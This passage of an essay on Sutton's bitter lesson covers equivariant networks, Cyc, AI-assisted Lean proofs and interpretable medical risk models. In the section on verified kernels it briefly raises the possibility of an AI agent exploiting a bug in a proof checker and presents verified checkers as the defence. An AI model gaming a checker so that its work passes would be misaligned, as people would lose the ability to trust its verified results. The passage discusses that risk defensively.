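- Learning further concepts never does harm, but it stops helping once the learner knows all the concepts worth collecting data about.
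- A learner who knows more concepts needs no more observations, and often fewer, to reach the same accuracy.

The theorems describe an ideal statistician who has correct knowledge and chooses what to observe, which differs from training a neural network. They still fit the history of protein prediction quite well, since SimpleFold dropped the specialised geometry after millions of structures had become available. Davies and Sankar add the condition that the data must cover every part of the problem. If the data leaves a part out, even an unlimited amount cannot replace knowledge about that part.

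### When the assumption is exact, computing cost decides

In the earlier learning-curve example, a structured method whose assumption is exactly true always needs a twenty-fifth as much data as the general method, so the general method's only possible advantage is using less computation. If the structured network needs 30 times as much computation per example, the general one reaches the same error with less total computation, provided that 25 times as many examples exist.

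Equivariant networks need more computation per example and often use chips less efficiently. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested whether their accuracy justifies the extra computation. They trained four designs to predict molecular energies and forces, using up to 34 million molecules, and fitted the error to a constant times C^−γ, where C is the computation used in training. A larger exponent γ means error falls faster as computation grows.

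| Design | γ | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.14 | about 130 times |
| Simple equivariant network | 0.17 | about 55 times |
| GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles | 0.26 | about 15 times |
| eSEN, which uses detailed directional features | 0.40 | about 6 times |

The ranking also held when compute was measured in hours of chip time. Giving the plain network five rotated copies of each molecule made training take six times as much compute and left γ unchanged. On these figures, built-in structure becomes more valuable with scale, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument. This result also differs from the farmer's case, perhaps because he has a short, fixed list of unknowns that enough trials can settle, while the variety of molecules is practically endless.

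However, symmetry alone cannot explain all the differences in the table. The three specialised designs all respect rotation, so the rise from 0.17 to 0.40 must come mostly from other features, such as their richer description of angles and directions. The small step from 0.14 to 0.17 comes closest to isolating the effect of symmetry. The plain network was also not a transformer, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that transformers became unstable when scaled up, and every model had to fit on a single chip.

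In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) scaled a plain transformer to a billion parameters. With the same training data and computation as an eSEN network, it reached competitive accuracy on some measures. The researchers gave it no information about which atoms influence one another, yet attention in its early layers faded at around 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of specialised networks usually place a fixed cutoff. In later layers, the range widened for atoms with few close neighbours.

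A fixed cutoff, unlike rotational symmetry, is slightly wrong, because electrical forces weaken with distance but never reach zero. A network that learns its own range can therefore improve on one with a fixed cutoff. But a plain network that has to learn that energy doesn't change when a system is rotated can at best match a network with that symmetry built in.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared equivariant and non-equivariant transformers on a problem about interacting rigid bodies. Training the non-equivariant transformers on transformed copies of the examples closed the gap in data efficiency, given enough passes through the data. But this took extra computation, and the equivariant transformers still performed better at every computing budget tested.

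Developers may be able to reduce that disadvantage. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a compromise in which a plain transformer is given an extra training objective that pushes its internal representation to change predictably when the molecule rotates. Large-scale pretraining may also help. Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues compared a particle-physics network with built-in symmetries to one that had learned the structure of the data through pretraining. On three difficult tasks, the two performed about equally well, within the statistical precision of the data. Building in the symmetry may therefore bring little benefit to a group that can reuse a pretrained model, but a group that has to train from scratch on scarce data has good reason to do it.

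## Language models and the human knowledge they contain

A physicist can state rotational symmetry in one line, but there is no such formula for common sense or for most of what people know about language. AI researchers have tried to give machines this knowledge by writing it out piece by piece and by training them on text that people wrote for other purposes.

### Cyc

The largest attempt to write out common-sense knowledge by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is about $7 an assertion. Liu traces the project to Lenat's earlier programs, which used rules of thumb to look for new ideas. They made promising discoveries but then stopped making progress. Lenat concluded that a program needs a broad base of common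 sense to keep making discoveries. He predicted that once people had supplied that base, Cyc would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

Lenat (1995) gives examples of common-sense facts: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Writers leave such facts out of books because readers already know them, so Lenat's staff had to write them down in a formal language.

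In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. By 2017 it had about 24 million rules and assertions, roughly a hundred times as many, and had still not reached the stage of learning independently. It did find customers, and Stanford Magazine names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those that asked for its help. Liu concludes that the project failed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sympathetic and holds that someone still had to solve the problem Lenat chose, though probably not with Cyc itself. The hundredfold increase over Lenat's estimate is good evidence for Sutton's view that no list of the world's contents is ever complete.

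Cyc could list exactly what it used to reach a conclusion, which a language model cannot do on its own. For example, given the rule about eating and the fact that Fred was asleep at 3 a.m., a system of this kind can conclude that Fred was not eating then. Cyc's inference engine could build arguments tens or hundreds of steps long. Anyone who disagreed with a conclusion could look for the faulty assertion and change it, as the doctor did with MYCIN. A language model can also write out a chain of steps, but those steps are further output and need not match the computation that produced the answer.

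### From linguists' rules to counted words

Statistical methods replaced linguists' rules in speech recognition, one of Sutton's examples. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech recognition work, joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Anna Rogers, a researcher in language processing, quotes the joke in slides for her ICLR Blogposts essay on Sutton.

A statistical recogniser chooses the words that maximise P(sound | words) × P(words). The first probability measures how well the words fit the recording, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose the first probability is 0.5 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.4 for "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" 100 times as often. "Recognise speech" then scores 80 times as high, so the recogniser chooses it without using any rule of grammar.

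The part of the recogniser that estimates P(words) is called a language model, and engineers built it by counting words in text. Today's language models do a far more elaborate version of the same job. Linguists were no longer involved, but the text still came from people, which is where the dispute over whether language models confirm Sutton's lesson begins.

### Rogers on the loophole in the lesson

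Rogers points out in ICLR Blogposts that Sutton's warning covers knowledge that researchers build into a system, but not knowledge that enters through the training data. A chess program can generate more games by playing itself, but somebody has to write each text a language model learns from, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. On this view, scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge and given researchers less control over which knowledge goes in.

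Rogers also argues that the old practice of writing rules has partly returned. Developers compare mixtures of training data to see which ones raise scores on chosen benchmarks. Instead of writing hundreds of patterns, as earlier researchers did, they collect hundreds of examples of each one. The comparison is fair as regards labour, since both jobs require someone to decide which patterns matter. But a model can also learn regularities from examples that the person who chose them never noticed, which is not possible with a written rule.

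Rogers's main illustration is weaker. When OpenAI reported results on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, it had privileged access to problems from the benchmark. Rogers does not know how OpenAI used them, and mentions that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

Her argument about rare patterns is the strongest of the three. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the pattern ranked r is proportional to 1/r. If a language had a million patterns that followed this law exactly, the most common 1,000 would make up 52% of all use, and the rarest 900,000 would make up 16%. Almost any large sample of text covers the common patterns, so nobody has to list them. But in a sample of ten million uses, the rarest pattern would appear 0.7 times on average, and about half of such samples would miss it altogether. Collecting more text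 captures more of the rare patterns, but there are always rarer ones that it misses. The author of a rule base can look up whether it covers a case, but the developer of a language model usually has to find the gaps one failure at a time.

### Sutton's own doubts about language models

Sutton is less sure than many of his readers that language models are an example of his lesson. In a September 2025 interview, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *Richard Sutton*, he described them as a way of using massive computation but also of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Language models would then be an example of the lesson because they relied on human knowledge and were overtaken.

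Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, and that nothing in its training defines the right thing to say. When it replies to someone and gets an unexpected answer, its weights stay the same. A system that learns from experience has a goal, tries something, sees the consequence and adjusts. NUS News's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that in a June 2025 talk, Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys, as an example of producing new knowledge in a way that language models could not.

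Patel accepted that most future learning would come from experience, but asked why it could not start from a language model. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge is possible in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. He suggested that researchers become psychologically locked into that approach, though he admitted this explanation was speculation.

The history of Go fits only half of this answer. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players, started from human games, and its successors did better without them. The human games were useful at first and unnecessary later, and using them did not stop DeepMind from moving on. Patel made a similar point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had compared human text to fossil fuel because its supply is limited. Patel replied that burning a non-renewable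 fuel had not put civilisation on a dead-end track.

Another objection concerns the amount of computation required, which is awkward for Sutton because his own argument depends on using computation well. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* estimates that repeating what evolution learned could take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, while training a current model takes about 10²⁶. Text gives a model some of what evolution learned for a tiny fraction of the computation. The comparison is unfair to Sutton, since he never proposed rerunning evolution, and AlphaZero learned chess from its own games in hours. But for subjects with no fast and accurate simulator, inherited knowledge saves a great deal of computation.

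### Why mathematics is a good test

When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton said it was different. A system has to learn from the physical world, but working out the consequences of assumptions is more like planning, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. A mathematical answer can also be right or wrong whatever people say about it, provided someone can check the proof.

Proofs written by language models are risky to rely on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complained to Fortune (2026) in July that the models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. A proof checker removes this risk by testing whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results under fixed rules of logic. In Lean, the checker most popular with mathematicians, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof in the same way regardless of who or what found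 it.

Lean comes with Mathlib, a library whose theorems any new proof can use. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors. Like Cyc, Mathlib is a large store of knowledge that people wrote in a formal language, but it has become far more useful. One likely reason is that the kernel checks every new theorem automatically, whereas a person had to judge whether each of Cyc's assertions was true. Sutton's 2001 complaint about knowledge that only people can check therefore doesn't apply to most of Mathlib.

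### From specialised provers to general models

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (January 2024) combined a hand-built engine of geometric rules with a small language model trained on artificial examples. The engine could deduce consequences but was poor at introducing new points. For example, in a proof that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine could then deduce that the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads.

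AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, dropped the geometric rules and learned by attempting proofs in Lean, much as AlphaZero learned by playing games. It reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2024, according to Lean's website. It needed AlphaGeometry's successor for the geometry problem, and people had translated the questions into Lean. A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal level by reading the questions and writing their answers in ordinary prose.

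General models then learned to use Lean as well. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent from May 2026 in which a language model suggested proofs and Lean checked them. It solved nine problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open. In August, a general-purpose model from Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of copies of the model worked together for 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of Lean. By comparison, Hales reports that his own checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. (Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs can be wordy: pruning cut another one from 500,000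 lines to 200,000.)

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the people running the project wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But the model followed other mathematicians' simplified version of the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in 1995. It also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. The first attempts failed because copies of the model lost track of what the others were doing. Anthropic credits the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that showed the copies which theorems depended on which. People designed the platform, but it contained no special knowledge of number theory.

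Fermat's Last Theorem already had a proof, so the achievement was checking it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, was still unproved when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026. He made it with the company's Claude model, which he guided for months, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

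In mathematics, general systems overtook the specialised ones within about two years, which fits Sutton's pattern. Those systems had learned from human writing and used human theorems, which supports Rogers's view of where they began. Rogers also argues in her slides that AI-generated training text can improve a model's form, but that the facts must keep coming from people. Her argument does not apply to mathematics, where a model can produce a new fact and a checker can confirm it. Rogers allows for such cases by limiting her claim to subjects in which human knowledge is a big part of what the model has to learn, and by excluding abstract logic.

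Sutton's forecast has not been settled. The Fermat and Riemann proofs both came from models trained on human text, so they cannot show what a system trained without it would have achieved. They are, however, evidence against the claim that starting with human knowledge always turns out badly.

The results also fit a position that Sutton's readers often treat as the opposite of his. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (2022), Marcus argued for hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, the rule-based handling of symbols found in logic and algebra. He counts any system that uses both as a hybrid, even if it learned to handle the symbols, so a language model that writes proofs for Lean clearly qualifies. Marcus also doubted that networks could learn to handle symbols reliably without built-in machinery, and the results count against his view on that point.

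### What a person still has to check

Lean lets people trust a theorem without understanding the model that found it, but some human checking remains. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, Buzzard gives four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof. Eight days later the Riemann proof put them to use, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records:

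- *Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?* People had already written the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had vetted the wording.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people reported that it did.
- *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in Mathlib.
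- *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. One of them, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, finished in about 28 minutes.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem needs human judgement. Buzzard shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean can quickly spot this error in two lines of code. Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, announced in October 2026, is much harder to read. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence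 that the statement is right. A proof rules out a false statement, but not a true one that differs from the intended theorem.

The formal theorem can also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a reader could easily assume so.

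Similarly, a formal proof can differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines the proof OpenAI announced in September that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. It finds that the formal version, checked in Lean, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but is not evidence for the written argument, which is the part people can learn from.

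### How far the checker itself is trustworthy

Lean's kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 it accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check. An older version of a second, independent checker also accepted the proof because of a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report that isolated the fault.

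They later added checkers that come with their own proof of correctness. One of these, con-leche, is proven never to accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under heavy human supervision, which makes it less accurate to describe Lean as hand-built. People chose the rules of logic, but AI increasingly writes the programs that apply them. Breitner, who supervised the work, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but still considered verified checkers the real fix because they make such an attempt much less likely to succeed (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

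### Trust without understanding

A reader can inspect each step of a Lean proof, which makes it far more readable than a model's weights. But reading the Riemann proof would take about eight years at five seconds a line and eight hours a day. Alpöge said that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has checked but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself by studying the argument.

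An event on the day of Alpöge's announcement illustrates what people gain by accepting that authority. Torres recounts that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months, but people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours. The community had certified Alpöge's proof by the next day, before anyone understood it.

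Lenat wanted a similar arrangement for everyday knowledge. According to Stanford Magazine, he argued in a late paper that joining Cyc to language models would make the models more trustworthy. Such a checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from Cyc's assertions, but not that the assertions are true, and common-sense rules have many exceptions. For example, half a table is usually not a table, but half of a table made by pushing two smaller ones together is. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by defining their terms exactly, but a doctor who wants to check a model's prediction about a patient has no set of axioms from which the right answer follows.

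## A pneumonia risk model: accuracy and readability on medical records

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

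The project went ahead with logistic regression anyway, because a third method, which learned if-then rules, had produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had relied on a model that had learned this pattern, it could have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had kept them alive.

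The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma rule too, though nobody had found it there. They knew several ways to correct the rule, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safer than they are. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

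Ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same kind of care. A model therefore scored better if it rated asthma patients as low-risk.

### One curve for each feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a generalized additive model. It computes the log-odds of death, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death, as a sum:

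log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few pair terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each x is a feature such as age, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A pair term covers two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A heat map can display each pair term. The pneumonia data had 46 features, and the training procedure kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 terms in all.

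Suppose such a model assesses a 75-year-old who is breathing fast and has asthma and chronic lung disease. The hospital admits patients whose risk is above 10%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Term | As learned | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Breathing rate | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Chronic lung disease | −0.3 | −0.3 |
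| Asthma | −0.7 | 0 |
| Sum (log-odds) | −2.4 | −1.7 |
| Probability of death | 8.3% | 15.4% |

Based on the learned model's prediction, the hospital would send this patient home. A doctor who looks through the graphs sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk, knows why that is misleading, and sets the term to zero. The hospital then admits the patient. The doctor could also set the term to +0.4, which would put the risk at 21.4%. The records don't show which value is right, because they contain little about asthma patients who got ordinary care. The edit replaces a learned number with hand-built knowledge, so its accuracy depends on the doctor's judgement.

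### How far the edit reaches

Setting the asthma term to zero removes it from the model, which then no longer responds to asthma directly, provided that no pair term includes asthma. A reader can confirm this by checking the 56 terms. Most unlearning methods offer no comparable proof that they have removed the knowledge they target.

The records haven't changed, so training on them again would bring the asthma term back. Asthma was one case of a wider pattern, in which patients who get prompt, intensive care look safer than they would be without it. The 2015 model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Caruana later added heart disease. In the invented example, the model still has the −0.3 term for chronic lung disease after the asthma edit. If the doctor removed that term too, the predicted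 risk would rise from 15.4% to 19.8%.

Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training doesn't solve the problem. People with asthma are more likely to wheeze or have other lung trouble, so a model trained without the column can lower the terms for those conditions instead. The pattern then spreads over features that nobody suspects. If the column stays in, much of the pattern collects in one visible term, which a doctor can edit after training.

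*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a way to address the cause more directly, by adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. The new model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. The obvious candidate is a record of how intensively doctors treated each patient. But if almost every asthma patient received intensive care, even that record could not show how they would have fared without it, and hospitals cannot ethically withhold care to find out.

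In 2022, Wang, Kale and colleagues presented an editing tool in *Interpretability, Then What?* and used it with a physician on the same pneumonia data. They set the asthma term to zero and wrote that further experiments were needed to show whether it should be adjusted more. They also flattened a drop in predicted risk above age 100. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether such an edit is right.

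Easy editing also has risks. When seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model, two agreed that a learned pattern made sense but flattened it anyway. One of those two also worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the pattern, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that care.

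### What readability cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with others, including random forests and LogitBoost, on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost are hard to read because each combines many decision trees.

| Model | Pneumonia (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
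|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, but on these pneumonia records the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them level with the additive model.

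The additive model is a general learning method restricted to a form that people can inspect, so it is readable without being hand-built. Medical experts in the original project had divided measurements such as age into clinically meaningful bands. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on those bands, it scored about 0.01 lower than when it learned its own curves. On this task, the restriction to an additive form lowered the score less than the experts' bands did.

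The model was much less readable on the readmission task, where it had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues discussed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients, rather than presenting the whole model. That can explain a prediction, but a fault like the asthma term could easily go unnoticed among the thousands of graphs left unexamined.

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) objects that even a single pair term is often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against what is known. Koike's alternative limits each pair term to one simple shape, a lopsided bell. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

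### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should use readable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. She objects to the usual alternative, which is to explain an opaque model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, she argues, while one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten, and a user can't tell which.

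An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different information. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation may use race even if the original does not.

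COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin compares COMPAS with a learned three-rule model, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The two models were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

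This comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS and Rudin expects people could read it if its owner published it. A better test is a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between readable models and explained black boxes.

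Readability can raise accuracy because it helps people find errors in the data. In Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. In the pneumonia model, an oddly shaped heart-rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the data had no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

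Rudin considers a rule that would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. She also considers a milder rule that would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. She concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, that companies would find it harder to profit from them, and that a ban applied too broadly could discourage useful products. Her main claim covers only structured data with meaningful features, such as age or prior arrests. For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy.

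### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

To explain why accurate readable models should be common, Rudin uses an idea named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model that does nearly as well on the training data as the best one:

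R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

F is the family of models considered, L is the average error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 12% of patients and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 13%.

Many different models often fit limited data about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely a simple model is to be close to one of them and therefore nearly as accurate. The proof assumes that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones, which has to be true of the problem at hand. Even if it is, the theorem guarantees only that a simple model exists, and finding it can take a lot of computation.

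The set is hard to measure, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb. If several very different kinds of model perform alike, the set is probably large. The five models in the table above differ by less than 0.015 on pneumonia, which suggests a large set. On the other pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, logistic regression trailed the network by 0.09, so the rule would not have suggested a large set there.

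Two equally accurate models in the set can lead to opposite recommendations for asthma patients. When the test data don't show which model is better, someone who knows medicine has to choose between them.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons on tabular data show no general conflict between quality and interpretability, though the gap in quality between interpretable and other models can be large on particular datasets. Sceptics of this approach hold that the two inherently conflict, a view that Potts (2025) describes and disputes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*.

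Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither method consistently performed better. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features. Most of the networks were small, and 70% of the datasets with a reported number of hidden layers involved a network with only one. The review is good evidence about routine applied work but weak evidence about what the best current networks can do.

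Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) put an additive model through a harder test in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. It placed 11th of 29 methods on 100 regression datasets and 7th of 32 on 200 classification datasets, with results comparable to those of leading boosted trees. But the model uses every pair of features, which on the pneumonia data would mean 1,035 pair terms instead of 10, far too many for a doctor to check.

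They also tested the models on cases that differ from the training data by cutting a region out of each dataset, training on the rest and testing on the missing region. The additive model's accuracy fell by less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on 18 of 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.25 in R², the share of variation that a model explains, but would be about 0.10 without two of the datasets. None of this involved patients, but a hospital's patients change over time, so the result counts in favour of additive models.

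Other readable models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one, boosted trees scored 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression 0.358. On another, boosted trees scored 0.638, the decision tree 0.448 and a neural network designed to be readable 0.634. The accuracy a developer gives up for readability therefore depends heavily on which readable model they choose.

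*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. Suppose three symptoms each occur independently in half of patients, and a disease is present exactly when a patient has an odd number of them. No single symptom or pair of symptoms helps predict the disease, so an additive model with pairwise terms can only guess, while a small decision tree can get every case right.

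The newest alternatives to additive models are models pretrained for tabular data in general. The review by Doohan and colleagues is of little help in judging them because its search ended in November 2024. Pretrained models could also be used with additive models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to choose which pairs of features an additive model should include.

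### Programs that people could read but not understand

All these comparisons rest on the assumption that people understand a model if its form is readable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested that assumption in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They studied FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes short programs, a scoring procedure keeps the best, and the language model writes variations on them. FunSearch's creators had said that the resulting programs tend to be interpretable.

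In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity while using as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. One FunSearch program, c12, was written for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100. It is a list of if-then statements, and Herrmann and Pallez understood it fairly easily. It puts an item in a bin if at most 7 units would be left over. Otherwise it uses only bins that would have more than 21 units left. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units left can never take another item. The program used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

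Another program, c14, is only a few lines long, but it defeated them. It scores each bin with this formula, where s is the item's size, b the space left in the bin and c the bin's capacity:

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

It then reverses the sign of the score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly, and subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not work out the effect of that last step from the code, so they had to run the program many times and compare its choices with those of simpler rules. They found that in most cases c14 uses a bin that the item fills exactly if there is one, and otherwise the emptiest bin in use that would have more than about 20 units left, a threshold that does not appear in the code. If there is no such bin, it opens a new one.

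Herrmann and Pallez wrote a rule with just two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for a loose fit. With the best thresholds, it used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 0.12% fewer than c14 on the kind of items FunSearch had evolved each program to pack. They admit that knowing a better solution than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs. The study covers only a handful of programs for one problem, but one clear case is enough to show that people can read every line of a program and still not be able to predict what it will do.

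The asthma term was easier to understand for two reasons. Its effect on the log-odds doesn't depend on the other terms, whereas a bin's score in c14 depends on its neighbour. Asthma was also a column in the data, and doctors already knew what it meant. Text has no such ready-made columns, so researchers who want to build a readable language model first have to find or create parts that people can understand.

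## A language model trained with few connections

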